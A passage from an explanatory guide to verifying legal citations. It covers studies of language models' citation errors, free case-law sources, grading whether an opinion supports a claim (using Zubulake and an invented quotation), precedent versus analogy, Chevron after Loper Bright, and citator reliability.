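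A checker who has identified the court correctly can still misjudge a case's authority on a question of state law. Federal courts often decide disputes under state law, usually because the parties come from different states, as in *Bevins*. They follow the state's highest court where it has ruled and otherwise predict how it would rule, but state courts do not have to accept the prediction. In deciding who may sue under Pennsylvania's consumer protection statute, Baylson relied partly on *Katz v. Aetna*, a 1992 Third Circuit decision that limits such suits to people who bought or leased something. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania state court could cite *Katz* as a federal court's reading of the statute, but not as a rule that Pennsylvania's courts had adopted. Baylson also cites a 1974 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision for the limit, which would be the stronger authority in state court.

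### Asking a model which court decided a case

A user might ask the model which court decided a case instead of looking it up. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models of the time: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 5,000 real cases from each level of the federal courts, gave the models each case's name and citation, and asked which court had decided it.

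| Level | Possible courts | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 1 | 0.5% or less |
| Courts of appeals | 13 | 49–70% |
| District courts | 94 | 82–87% |

The near-perfect score for the Supreme Court is little evidence that the models knew the cases, because every citation included the reporter, and "U.S." identifies the Supreme Court. For the other levels, the reporter identified the kind of court but not which one. Random guessing would be wrong about 92 percent of the time among 13 courts and 99 percent among 94. The models had therefore learned something about which courts decided the cases, but not nearly enough to check a citation.

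Dahl and colleagues also found that the models tended to attribute too many cases to the best-known courts. The models did well when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes for any case.

These results describe models from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better, especially with a search tool. No one seems to have repeated the court question on newer models. Verma's test of citation checking leaves out the difference between binding and persuasive authority. The closest newer work is *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), which tested 21 models without search tools on material from 1,000 American opinions. When the models had to name the authorities that a court had relied on, none scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of the low-scoring answers to questions asking for a citation or case named a specific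 but wrong one.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to find and correct wrong volumes, pages and reporters. Scores were higher on this task, but they are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 45, while a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored about 58. The smaller model is very unlikely to have memorized more case law, so the scores probably depend partly on other factors, such as how readily a model calls a citation wrong. They are a poor reason to trust a model's memory over a lookup.

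### Where to read the opinions

American opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has all of them. CanLII, a nonprofit database that Canada's law societies maintain, comes much closer to complete coverage of Canadian opinions. Britain's National Archives runs a free service called Find Case Law.

| Source | Price | Coverage | Pinpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court websites | Usually free | That court's decisions, often only recent ones | Rarely show reporter pages |
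| PACER, the U.S. federal courts' records system | Per-page fees, though opinions marked as such are free | Federal court filings and decisions | The court's own page numbers |
| CourtListener | Free | Large but incomplete | Reporter pages sometimes missing |
| Westlaw and Lexis | By subscription, or up to $100 a query | Very broad, with many unpublished decisions | Reporter pages |
| CanLII | Free | All Canadian courts, generally complete after 2001 | Paragraph numbers in modern decisions |
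| Find Case Law | Free | Mainly courts in England and Wales and UK tribunals; incomplete for older cases | Paragraph numbers in modern decisions |

Liu and colleagues cite a law library for the figure of $100 a query. They also point out that people without lawyers are the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to have a subscription.

Unpublished decisions are the hardest to check for free. Many have no reporter citation, so writers identify them by a Westlaw or Lexis number, which works only in the database that assigned it. Someone without a subscription can still search by name, court, date and docket number. For *Tinch*, looking up the docket number would have been enough to expose the problem, because Pennsylvania's courts post docket sheets online for free.

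How much an empty search result proves depends on the database's coverage. Suppose a checker looks up 1,000 citations, 50 of them fabricated, in a database that holds 95 percent of real cases. The search will find none of the 50 fabrications, but it will also miss about 48 real cases, so an empty result is nearly as likely to mean a gap in the database as a fabrication. If the database held 99.5 percent of real cases, it would miss only about five, and roughly nine in ten empty results would be fabrications. This is why a Canadian tribunal could reasonably write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", though an American court can't assume the same about any free database.

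Liu and colleagues note that free collections are more likely to lack the niche cases that newer models cite. A second search often helps. Their GPT-5 checker searched elsewhere and confirmed 40 of the 132 real citations missing from CourtListener's lookup. If other searches fail, the person checking can ask whoever cited the case for a copy. Judge Baylson ordered the lawyer in *Bevins* to supply the opinions, and he supplied none. A copy also needs checking, because the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* answered a similar order with opinions that ChatGPT had written.

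A free copy may also not help a checker confirm the page. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' software retrieved, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers. The official copy of *Bevins* is free on a government website, but it has the court's own page numbers, 1 to 14, which do not match those Westlaw adds to its copy. A checker whose copy has no page numbers can search for the quoted words or the point itself, and record the pinpoint as unconfirmed. Canadian courts and tribunals largely avoid the problem by numbering their paragraphs, so "para. 37" is the same passage in every copy.

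## Comparing the opinion with the proposition

After finding the right opinion, the checker can compare it with the sentence that cites it to see whether it supports the claim. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that lawyers cannot meet their duty of candor without reading and understanding the authorities they rely on. Even careful readers miss things, and a fixed procedure lets a second person see where the first reader missed something.

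Most of the examples below come from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, because a real filing contained an invented quotation from it. Laura Zubulake, who worked in Asian equities sales at the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and retaliation. She wanted e-mails that survived only on backup tapes, and UBS estimated that restoring them would cost about $175,000. The filing cited the ruling that lawyers call *Zubulake I*. In that ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Judge Scheindlin (2003) worked out when a court should make the party requesting electronic documents pay for producing them.

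### Splitting the sentence and finding the passage

A sentence can make several claims under one citation, and the opinion may support only some of them. Suppose a lawyer cites *Zubulake I* for this:

> The court held that a party who wants e-mails from backup tapes must pay to restore them.

The lawyer claims that the court decided the point ("held"), that it was discussing backup tapes, that the requesting party pays, and that courts have no choice ("must"). The checker writes these down separately, since it is otherwise easy to approve the whole sentence because the topic matches.

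The checker then turns to the pinpoint page and reads the whole section around it, as well as the conclusion. On page 320, Scheindlin wrote that for e-mails on backup tapes it was "appropriate to consider cost shifting", which means making the party who asked for the evidence pay for it. The lawyer's sentence has the same topic and payer, but its "must" is stronger than "appropriate to consider". The sentence is also wrong about the result, because on page 324 she ordered UBS to restore five tapes at its own expense and postponed deciding who would pay for the rest.

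When a passage supports a claim, the checker copies it next to the claim. Verma included a similar rule in a prompt for checking software. Under that rule, the model must not say that a page "expressly states" something unless the page contains those words or a close paraphrase. People need the rule too, because someone who knows a case by reputation can easily think they remember a sentence that isn't in it.

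A single passage can show that a claim has support. To show that it has none, the checker has to read the whole opinion.

### Who is speaking

An opinion contains many sentences that the court did not adopt. The judge's name at the top of each separate opinion shows whether a passage belongs to the majority, to a dissent, or to a concurrence, in which a judge agrees with the result but writes separately. In *United States v. Seckinger*, the Supreme Court's rule about reading contract language against the party who drafted it is on pages 884 and 885 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*. The discussion of a contract clause on pages 890 and 891 is part of the dissent.

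The opening words of an opinion can also show whether a majority agreed on its reasoning. *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a Supreme Court case on voting rights, begins by stating that Justice Kennedy "announced the judgment of the Court" rather than the usual "delivered the opinion of the Court". No majority agreed on the reasoning, so a lawyer who cites it has to identify it as a plurality opinion.

Judges also report the parties' arguments before answering them. A word search of *Zubulake I* would find, on page 317, the statement that Zubulake "is not entitled to any further discovery" (the exchange of evidence before trial). This was UBS's argument, and Scheindlin called it unpersuasive in the next sentence. But a judge may also report an argument and then accept it. In *Zubulake V*, her fifth written ruling in the case, Scheindlin reported Zubulake's complaint that e-mails UBS had produced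 late would have changed how she questioned every witness. Scheindlin then adopted the argument "in full", since UBS had not rebutted it. The words "plaintiff argues" don't show which way the court ruled, so they are a reason to keep reading.

Courts quote other courts too, sometimes to disagree with them. Page 316 of *Zubulake I* lists eight factors for deciding who pays, which Scheindlin took from an earlier decision, *Rowe*. She criticized the list and replaced it on page 322 with seven factors of her own. A lawyer who cited page 316 for "the eight-factor *Zubulake* test" would credit her with the test she replaced.

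Even when a court agrees with the words it quotes, the citation should name their source. In *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier*, the Eleventh Circuit quotes a Supreme Court case, *Gallick*, on courts' duty to reconcile a jury's answers. Crediting only the Eleventh Circuit would make the authority look weaker than it is.

### Holding, facts and stage

To separate holding from dictum, the checker notes what the parties asked the court to decide and what the court ordered, then asks whether the passage is part of the reasoning that connects them. Scheindlin wrote in *Zubulake I* that it would be "wholly inappropriate" even to consider making Zubulake pay for e-mails that UBS could search cheaply. That is a holding because she ordered UBS to produce those e-mails at its own expense. She also wrote that courts should allow extensive discovery in cases with a broad public impact and gave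 class actions over toxic substances as a possible example. Zubulake's case was one employee's claim against her employer, so the remark about class actions is dictum.

Next, the checker lists the facts that the court relied on and compares them with the proposition. If the proposition omits one of these facts, it may be leaving out a condition. Liu and colleagues created one of their test errors by removing such a limit. They started with a brief's statement that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge, meaning an unlawful firing in revenge for something the worker did. They changed it to a statement that no private policy could support such a claim under Kansas law.

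The stage of the case limits what the court can have found. *Zubulake I* describes a manager who ridiculed Zubulake in front of her coworkers, but only as something she "alleges". The ruling decided a pretrial dispute over evidence, so it does not support the sentence "The court found that her manager ridiculed her." A ruling on a motion to dismiss needs the same care, because at that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. To penalize UBS for deleting e-mails, Scheindlin wrote an instruction in *Zubulake V* telling the future jury that it was "permitted, but not required" to infer that the missing e-mails would have hurt UBS. A lawyer therefore could not cite the ruling for the claim that missing e-mails prove discrimination.

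When the cited case is an appeal, the checker also needs to know the standard of review, which is how much the appeals court defers to the decision below. Trial judges have discretion over the penalty for destroying evidence, as Scheindlin noted in *Zubulake V*. An appeals court that upholds such a penalty decides that the judge was allowed to choose it, and other judges remain free to choose differently.

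A model can easily drop qualifiers when it condenses a passage. In *Zubulake V*, Scheindlin listed precautions that lawyers should take to preserve a client's documents, and warned that these "may not be enough (or may be too much) in some cases". A summary without the warning would present her advice for typical cases as a fixed checklist. A checker can also be too strict. On page 434, Scheindlin wrote that counsel "should instruct" employees to hand over copies of their relevant files. A checker who read only that page would conclude that a brief using "must" overstated the duty, but the citation would be sound, because she wrote in her conclusion, on page 439, that counsel "must also call for" such copies.

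### Quotations and signals

A quotation can be inaccurate even when the citation next to it is correct. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces a law firm's explanation to a court, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to help with a first draft and failing to check the quotations. The firm now requires its staff to check every citation and quotation against a source such as Lexis.

The checker compares the quotation with the opinion word for word, including the changes the writer has marked. Brackets show substituted words and an ellipsis shows omitted ones. Both are legitimate, but they can mislead, for example if the ellipsis replaces a clause that begins with "unless".

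A word search can miss a genuine quotation because many online copies of opinions contain scanning errors. In one copy of *Zubulake I*, the word "evidence" runs across a page break and appears as "evi-*323denee". A copy of *Zubulake V* has "destruetion" for "destruction". It is safer to search for a few distinctive words from different parts of the quotation and then read the page.

The checker leaves the citation signal until last, because the right signal depends on what the opinion says. Adding *see* or *cf.* can correct an overly direct link between the case and the proposition, but not a misstatement of what the court did.

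### A grading scale

The checker can now grade each claim. The examples in this table are all claims that a lawyer might cite to *Zubulake I*.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The checker can copy out a passage in which the court states the claim, or from which it follows without adding a fact or dropping a condition | Courts should consider cost-shifting only for data that is relatively hard to access |
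| Partly supported | The claim fails that test, but the checker can write down a narrower version that passes | Courts should consider cost-shifting for electronic data |
| Not supported | The checker has read the whole opinion, and the court neither stated nor rejected the claim | A party who expects a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting documents |
| Contradicted | The court decided or stated the opposite, or rejected the claim when a party made it | Producing electronic evidence is always an undue burden |
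| Cannot be determined | The checker lacks text that could settle the question, or the passage is so unclear that two careful readers disagree | Any claim cited to a footnote, if the only available copy has no footnotes |

The rule in the "not supported" example is real, and Scheindlin stated it in *Zubulake IV*. Citing the wrong opinion in the series still leaves the proposition unsupported, even though the law is right and the case name is the same.

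If a sentence needs a single grade, it is contradicted when any of its claims is contradicted. If some claims are supported and others are not, it is usually partly supported. But if the argument depends on an unsupported claim, the sentence is not supported, however many minor details are correct.

Choosing between "not supported" and "contradicted" can be hard when the cited text contains a general rule and the writer claims an exception. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written Chinese legal reports, gives an example. One report claimed that a donor who promises real estate in a divorce agreement cannot use the ordinary right to revoke a gift. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which lets donors revoke a gift before they transfer it, with a few exceptions, none of them about divorce. Read alone, the article points against the claim, but it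 does not address divorce agreements, so "not supported" seems the fairer grade.

Researchers differ in how they score the middle of such scales. Li and colleagues give half credit for partial support, while Yuan and Wang (2026) give none in *L-MARS*, their study of a system that answers legal questions. Li and colleagues also give full credit on a test when there is too little material to apply it, whereas Yuan and Wang count a source that the checking software cannot reach as a failure. Giving full credit may be reasonable in a benchmark that compares systems, since it avoids penalizing them for gaps in the material. But a lawyer about to file a brief should treat "cannot be determined" as a check that still has to be done.

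### The invented *Zubulake* quotation

The filing cited page 322 of *Zubulake I* for these two sentences, according to Verma:

> "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance. The duty to supervise is nondelegable."

The writer claims that the court wrote these words on that page. The quotation also contains two claims about the law: that lawyers must actively monitor compliance and that they cannot delegate the duty to supervise.

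Page 322 begins with the end of a passage about why companies keep data. It continues with a securities rule on stockbrokers' records, lists the seven factors for deciding who pays, and starts to explain how to weigh them. It contains nothing about lawyers supervising anyone. The body of the opinion is about the cost of producing e-mails, and neither sentence is in it. The cited opinion therefore supports neither claim about the law, and the quotation is false.

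The person correcting the brief also needs to know whether the words come from somewhere else. Searching a whole database for the first sentence of the quotation leads to *Zubulake V*, 229 F.R.D. 422. On page 432, Scheindlin wrote a sentence that begins with the same eight words and continues "so that all sources of discoverable information are identified and searched". The first half of the quotation is therefore real wording from a different opinion, but it ends with a period where the original sentence continues. The two decisions have the same case name, court, judge and reporter series, and later courts have quoted the sentence from page 432. A model that generated the citation without looking it up could plausibly have attached the sentence to the wrong volume, though nobody has established that this happened.

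The second sentence does not appear in the body of either opinion. In *Zubulake V*, Scheindlin did write that counsel must oversee the client's efforts to preserve documents, and that a client cannot be trusted to comply "without the active supervision of counsel". She also set limits:

- On page 432, she wrote that a later discovery of new sources does not show that the lawyer made too little effort.
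- On page 433, she wrote that the duty must be reasonable, and that a lawyer need not monitor her client "like a parent watching a child".
- On page 435, she accepted, quoting another source, that lawyers need not supervise every step and may rely on their clients in some respects.
- On page 436, she concluded that the duty to preserve and produce documents ultimately "rests on the party".

None of this settles whether a lawyer may delegate the supervision to someone else, such as a colleague. Verma's view that the invented sentence reflects the *Zubulake* series is fair about supervision but too generous about "nondelegable". Someone could argue from page 435 that *Zubulake V* contradicts the sentence. But relying on a client for some steps is different from handing over the duty, so "not supported" is the safer grade.

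| Part of the quotation | *Zubulake I* (cited) | *Zubulake V* |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence, as a quotation | False | Real words, but cut short |
| First sentence, as a claim about the law | Not supported | Supported, within limits |
| Second sentence, as a quotation | False | False |
| Second sentence, as a claim about the law | Not supported | Not supported |

"Nondelegable" is believable partly because courts do use the word about lawyers. In a July ruling (Delaware Courts, 2026), a judge called the duties of candor and reasonable inquiry before filing nondelegable, and added that counsel cannot meet them by relying on a paralegal or an AI program. But those duties concern what a lawyer tells the court, while the *Zubulake* rulings concern a client's documents.

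The checker should also ask whether the real sentence from *Zubulake V* is a holding. Scheindlin penalized only UBS, whose employees had deleted e-mails despite clear instructions, and not its lawyers, which suggests the sentence is dictum. However, she described the central question as whether UBS and its counsel had taken all necessary steps. She also found that counsel had failed to ask one key employee for her files, which contributed to the late production that UBS had to pay for. There is a good argument for each reading, so "the court explained" is safer than "the court held". The difference matters less than usual because a district court's decision binds no other court.

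A corrected version would read:

> A lawyer whose client has to preserve documents "must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance." *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 229 F.R.D. 422, 432 (S.D.N.Y. 2004).

The lawyer has to remove the claim about delegation or find another authority for it. Deleting only the quotation marks would leave a false statement of law, as the Delaware judge found when another lawyer tried that.

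### *Blackwell* and the gift contract

In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a 2025 federal case in Pennsylvania, a defense lawyer cited pages 1128 and 1129 of *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a decision of the state's Superior Court. The lawyer said the court had "emphasized" that a plaintiff must demonstrate the precise defamatory content and origin of statements, even embarrassing or upsetting ones. That sentence makes three separate claims about the opinion, namely that it requires a plaintiff to show what was said, that it requires a plaintiff to show who said it, and that the court emphasized these requirements rather than mentioning them in passing.

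The right grade is "not supported" because Liu and colleagues found nothing in the opinion on the point. "Contradicted" would be wrong because the court didn't reject such a requirement either. Pennsylvania law may well have one, but the lawyer would need to cite a case in which a court imposed it. The verb "demonstrate" would also need checking, because the brief appears to have supported a motion to dismiss, and at that stage a plaintiff has to allege facts but not yet prove them. Even a decision about what a plaintiff must prove at trial might therefore not have supported the claim.

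The second example comes from an AI-written report in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The report described a real Chinese appellate judgment about a family's property agreement, one clause of which transferred a right to use land. According to the report, the court treated this arrangement as a gift contract. It was actually one of the parties who argued that the clause was a gift contract, in order to revoke the gift. The court rejected that argument because the clause was one term of a larger agreement and could not be read separately, and because the transfer, unlike a gift, was not free of charge.

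The claim is contradicted, and the checker would catch the error by asking who was speaking. A word search could mislead a hurried reader, because "gift contract" appears both in "gift contract dispute", the judgment's name for this type of lawsuit, and in the party's argument, so the claim would seem to be confirmed twice. Reporting the opposite of what a court ruled is an error in any legal system, though Li and colleagues warn that common-law countries may need further tests, such as whether a decision is binding and how later courts treated it.

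### The objection that support is a matter of argument

A lawyer might object that this procedure checks legal arguments too literally. No two cases have identical facts, so relying on any precedent means extending it a little. Lawyers are also expected to read helpful cases broadly and harmful ones narrowly. Verma accepts part of this, noting that legal arguments often work by analogy and do not follow strictly from the cited text. If so, the label "unsupported" may only reflect the opposing side's dislike of a citation.

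Legal philosophers have given reasons to take the objection seriously. Frederick Schauer argued that whether two cases are alike depends on which features we treat as relevant, and that the facts alone do not settle which ones are. In the invented case of *Orrin v. Pell*, the problem was a failed light on a shared stairway. A lawyer could also describe it as a hazard in a shared area, or as a repair the landlord was responsible for, and each description suggests a broader rule than the last. Kent Greenawalt wrote about a related uncertainty over whether later courts must follow a rule as the earlier court worded it or only a narrower version that the facts required.

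But a distinction Grant Lamond draws in this literature answers much of the objection. In an argument from precedent, the new case is the same as the old one in the relevant respects, while in an argument from analogy it is only similar. A binding precedent settles the matter for the later court, but an analogy only gives it a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Schauer similarly pointed out that a lawyer chooses an analogy because it helps, whereas a judge cannot choose whether to follow a binding precedent. A lawyer who presents an analogy as a holding therefore misinforms the judge about how free she is to disagree.

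The procedure allows lawyers to extend a case, but they must report accurately what the court did and argue openly for the extension. Scheindlin did this in *Zubulake I*. The judge in an earlier case, *McPeek v. Ashcroft*, had ordered the Justice Department to restore one year of one person's e-mails as a test. Scheindlin quoted that order, explained that a sample would replace guesswork with evidence, and told UBS to restore five tapes. A reader can see which part came from *McPeek* and which was hers. If she had written that *McPeek* requires companies to restore five tapes, she would have misreported the case, even though her order would have been the same.

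The same difference can appear in a brief. Suppose a tenant wrote to her landlord about a loose floorboard inside her own apartment, and he ignored the letter for a month. Her lawyer could write either of these:

> Under *Orrin*, a landlord must pay for injuries from any hazard that a tenant reports in writing.

> In *Orrin*, a landlord left a hazard in a shared area unfixed for three weeks after written notice, and the court made him pay for the injury it caused. The same rule should apply inside an apartment if only the landlord may make repairs there.

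The first version is a false report, because the *Orrin* court limited its rule to shared areas. In the second, the lawyer reports the case accurately and then argues for something new, which the word "should" makes clear. The judge may reject the argument, but the lawyer hasn't misled the judge. The lawyer could not add that the *Orrin* court was concerned about who controls repairs, because the court gave no such reason, so she would have to offer it as her own.

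### Where the line stays unclear

Even after all this, experienced legal analysts sometimes disagree about difficult citations. One difficulty arises when the court itself worded its rule broadly, as the *Orrin* court did when it referred to "a hazard" in a case about a light. If a lawyer repeats the court's word, it seems reasonable to grade the sentence as supported, as long as it includes the conditions about written notice and the three weeks and does not hide what the hazard was.

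Omissions are harder to judge because their importance depends on the client. Li and colleagues separate minor omissions, which carry no penalty in their scoring, from key ones, which lose half the credit, but there is no formula for telling them apart. For example, leaving out the three weeks in *Orrin* is serious if the client's landlord had her letter for one afternoon, but harmless if he ignored it for six months. A checker therefore needs to know the client's facts as well as the sentence and the opinion.

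Later decisions sometimes cite an old case for a broad principle that its text barely contains, and lawyers learn to associate the case with that principle. A citation to the old case alone would fail the test for support, though many judges would accept it without comment. The lawyer can avoid this problem by also citing a later decision in which a court stated the principle.

It is also unclear how small an inference must be before a writer can leave out *see*, or how firm a court's remark must be before the writer can say the court "recognized" a point rather than "suggested" it. When careful readers disagree about either question, the writer can quote the court and put the disputed inference in a separate sentence. This takes up space in a brief with a page limit, but it lets the judge decide whether to accept the inference.

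## Checking whether the precedent is still law

A citation that passes every check so far can still fail if the law has changed since the court wrote the opinion. The text of an overruled opinion stays the same, so the checker has to find out what courts and legislatures did later.

### How a decision loses force

Lawyers use "negative treatment" for anything a later court does to weaken an earlier decision, from overruling it to declining to apply it, and the effects differ greatly. Several later events could affect a citation to *Orrin v. Pell*, the invented decision of a state's highest court about the dark stairway.

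| Event | Example | What happens to *Orrin* |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling | In another case, the same court decides that landlords owe nothing for injuries in shared areas | It no longer binds anyone on that point |
| Replacement by statute | The legislature gives landlords 60 days to make repairs | The statute controls the cases it covers |
| Limitation | The same court confines the rule to failed lights | It binds only in cases about lights |
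| Distinguishing | A trial judge refuses to apply it to a tenant who only telephoned | It still binds in cases of written notice |
| Criticism | An appeals judge follows it but calls the rule unfair | It still binds, though the highest court may reconsider it |
| Conflict | A neighboring state's highest court rejects the rule | It still binds at home but persuades less elsewhere |

A decision is reversed when a higher court changes its result on appeal in the same case. The higher court can also vacate the decision, which cancels it without necessarily rejecting its reasoning. In 2023, for example, the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Rahimi* that the government could not ban people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2024, so a brief that correctly described the Fifth Circuit's law in May was wrong by July.

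Only a court with authority over a precedent can overrule it. The Supreme Court has told lower courts to keep following its decisions until it overrules them, even if its later rulings have undermined their reasoning. A lawyer therefore makes an error by calling a Supreme Court case "no longer good law" just because several circuits have criticized it.

An opinion often decides several questions, and a later court may reject the answer to just one of them. So the checker has to ask whether the case is still law for the proposition the brief cites it for.

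### *Chevron* after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) was one of the most cited decisions in American law. Congress had required permits for new "stationary sources" of air pollution in certain areas but had not made clear whether a source was one smokestack or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat the whole plant as one source. A company could then replace equipment without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise.

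The Supreme Court upheld the agency's rule and set out a two-step approach. If a statute is clear, a court applies it. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court accepts the agency's reading if that reading is reasonable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that "*Chevron* is overruled". It reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how courts review federal agencies, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may no longer defer to an agency's interpretation just because a statute is ambiguous, but they may still give weight to the agency's view and must respect any discretion that Congress has lawfully given it.

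In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*'s method of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, but wrote that *Chevron*'s holding on the Clean Air Act is still precedent. A lawyer can therefore still cite *Chevron* for that holding, but not as authority for deferring to an agency's interpretation.

| Proposition cited to *Chevron* | Status |
|---|---|
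| A court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | Overruled |
| The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to let states treat a plant as one source | Still law |
| A court must apply a statute whose meaning is clear | Still correct, but a lawyer should cite a case without this history |
| Federal courts once deferred to agencies under a two-step test | Accurate as history |

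A lawyer who cites *Chevron* for its Clean Air Act holding should add that *Loper Bright* overruled it on other grounds, so that the judge doesn't suspect a mistake. *Loper Bright* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not stop state courts from deferring to their own state's agencies.

Thousands of other decisions had relied on *Chevron*, and the Court said it was not calling them into question. A party who wants to overturn one needs a better reason than the court's use of *Chevron*. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), for instance, the Supreme Court deferred to the government's reading of a family-planning statute and upheld limits on abortion counseling in clinics with federal funding. A lawyer can still cite *Rust* for the holding that the statute permitted those limits, but not for the rule that courts must defer.

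The protection for these older decisions has uncertain limits. A court that upheld a regulation under *Chevron* may have decided only that the agency's reading was reasonable, not that it was the best one. If the agency later adopts a different reading, lawyers can argue about how much the old decision settles.

### What a citator's symbols mean

The main American citators label a later court's treatment of a case with a symbol, such as a colored flag, and a short phrase, such as "distinguished by" (Kirschenfeld, 2016, *Yellow Flag Fever*). Shepard's, owned by LexisNexis, draws its phrases from a fixed, ranked list, while KeyCite, on Westlaw, takes its wording from the cases. Kirschenfeld found the fixed list slightly more accurate in the limited sense he tested.

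A citator's symbol applies to the whole case. Westlaw puts a red flag on a decision that is no longer good law for at least one of its points, so *Chevron* carries the same flag whether a lawyer cites it on deference or on air pollution. Vanderbilt University warns in its research guide that a court may have treated a case negatively on a different issue from the one the reader needs it for. A lawyer can only tell which issue was affected by reading the later decisions.

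A missing flag is also limited evidence that a case is still good law. It means that the citator has recorded no negative treatment serious enough to flag, perhaps because no later court has discussed the case. An appeals court's 2010 decision deferring to an agency under *Chevron* might have no negative citations, even though the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Westlaw has a separate orange warning for cases that rely on an overruled one, but a checker should not count on software to catch them all.

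A careful check goes beyond the symbol:

1. Run the citator on the day of filing, because a court may have acted since the draft.
2. Open the list of negative decisions, starting with those from courts that could have reversed or overruled the case.
3. Read the passage in each that discusses the case, and compare its subject with the proposition in the brief.
4. If the opinion interpreted a statute, read the statute's current text.
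5. If the opinion took its rule from an older case, run the citator on that case as well.

People without a subscription can often use a citator at a public law library. A free search for the case's name with "overruled" or "abrogated" is a weaker substitute, because it returns decisions that mention some other overruled case and misses decisions in which the court used different words.

### How often citators are wrong

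Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared three citators in 2018: Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg's BCite. He started with 73 published Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). He then collected 357 pairs of decisions in which the later one cited the earlier one and at least one citator had labeled the relationship negative. He read the later opinions and judged the labels himself.

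All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs (15 percent), and they also agreed on the kind of negative treatment in 40 (11 percent). Hellyer counted a failure when a citator omitted a negative treatment, labeled it positive or neutral, or described it as the wrong kind of negative. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives his overall failure rates as 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite.

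Some of these failures would matter little in practice. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), a review of the study, notes that the later decisions the citators left out were unpublished. Others were serious. The Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample, and every citator got at least one of the four wrong, with one describing three of them as something other than overruled. Such an error can also affect how the citator labels other decisions about the same case.

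The failure rates do not mean that Shepard's misleads a lawyer about one case in three, because a citator could miss one negative treatment of a case and still flag the case for another. The old decisions had an average of about five negative labels each. But the sample leaves out any negative treatment that all three citators missed, which makes the rates too low. The decisions all came from one court and one month, and the citators may have improved over the past eight years. Hellyer showed the vendors his results before publication and answered some of their objections in the article.

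The study gives a decent reason to check an important case in two citators. If Shepard's and KeyCite failed independently, both would fail on about 13 percent of the negative treatments in the sample (0.33 × 0.38). The real figure is probably higher because a vague opinion is hard for any editor to label.

Newer comparisons come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the result. LexisNexis reported in *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025), its fifth consecutive annual comparison of the two, that Shepard's delivers "substantially more analytical content" than KeyCite. The amount of content is weak evidence of accuracy. Shepard's has symbols for positive and neutral treatment, while KeyCite reserves its flags for warnings, so a sound case would normally have a Shepard's symbol and no KeyCite flag.

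Filevine, a legal software company, launched a citator in 2026 to compete with those of Westlaw and Lexis. Its product manager, John Rizner, checked one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, and found 28 negative treatments in published opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41 percent. If that is a percentage of all the distinct decisions found, 12 were on both services, 16 only on Westlaw and one only on Lexis. Rizner concluded that users of either service might miss opinions, but by those counts a Westlaw user would have missed only one in this case. He did not report whether the negative labels that appeared on only one service were correct.

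Filevine's letter cites a 2013 study by Susan Nevelow Mart, which found only a 33 percent overlap between KeyCite and Shepard's results for 90 cases. Mart was studying whether the citators led researchers to relevant decisions on a legal topic, so her figure does not show how often the citators are wrong about whether a case is still law.

Filevine's citator starts from a passage that the lawyer highlights. It follows citations to the case, searches for later opinions with similar reasoning, and uses language models to describe any conflicts. This could help with a case like *Chevron*, whose status as good law depends on the passage. It could also find contradictory decisions that don't cite each other, which a citator that relies only on citations would miss.

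Rizner confirmed to Legal Tech Monitor that, with this design, a lawyer who checks one holding might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another. The collection also doesn't yet include statutes and regulations, so the lawyer still has to check separately whether a legislature has replaced the rule. Filevine's chief executive says the product is at least as good as the established citators, but a comparison on a single case is weak evidence of that.

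### Recognizing an overruling

A lawyer might instead give a language model the later opinion and ask what it did to the earlier case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this on 236 Supreme Court decisions from 1810 onward in which a majority expressly overruled at least one earlier decision. The median opinion was more than 17,000 words long, including dissents.

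The researchers gave five models the full text and asked which case or cases the Court had overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them. In a separate test, they named both cases and asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier. The right answer was always yes, but a model could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling |
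|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% |

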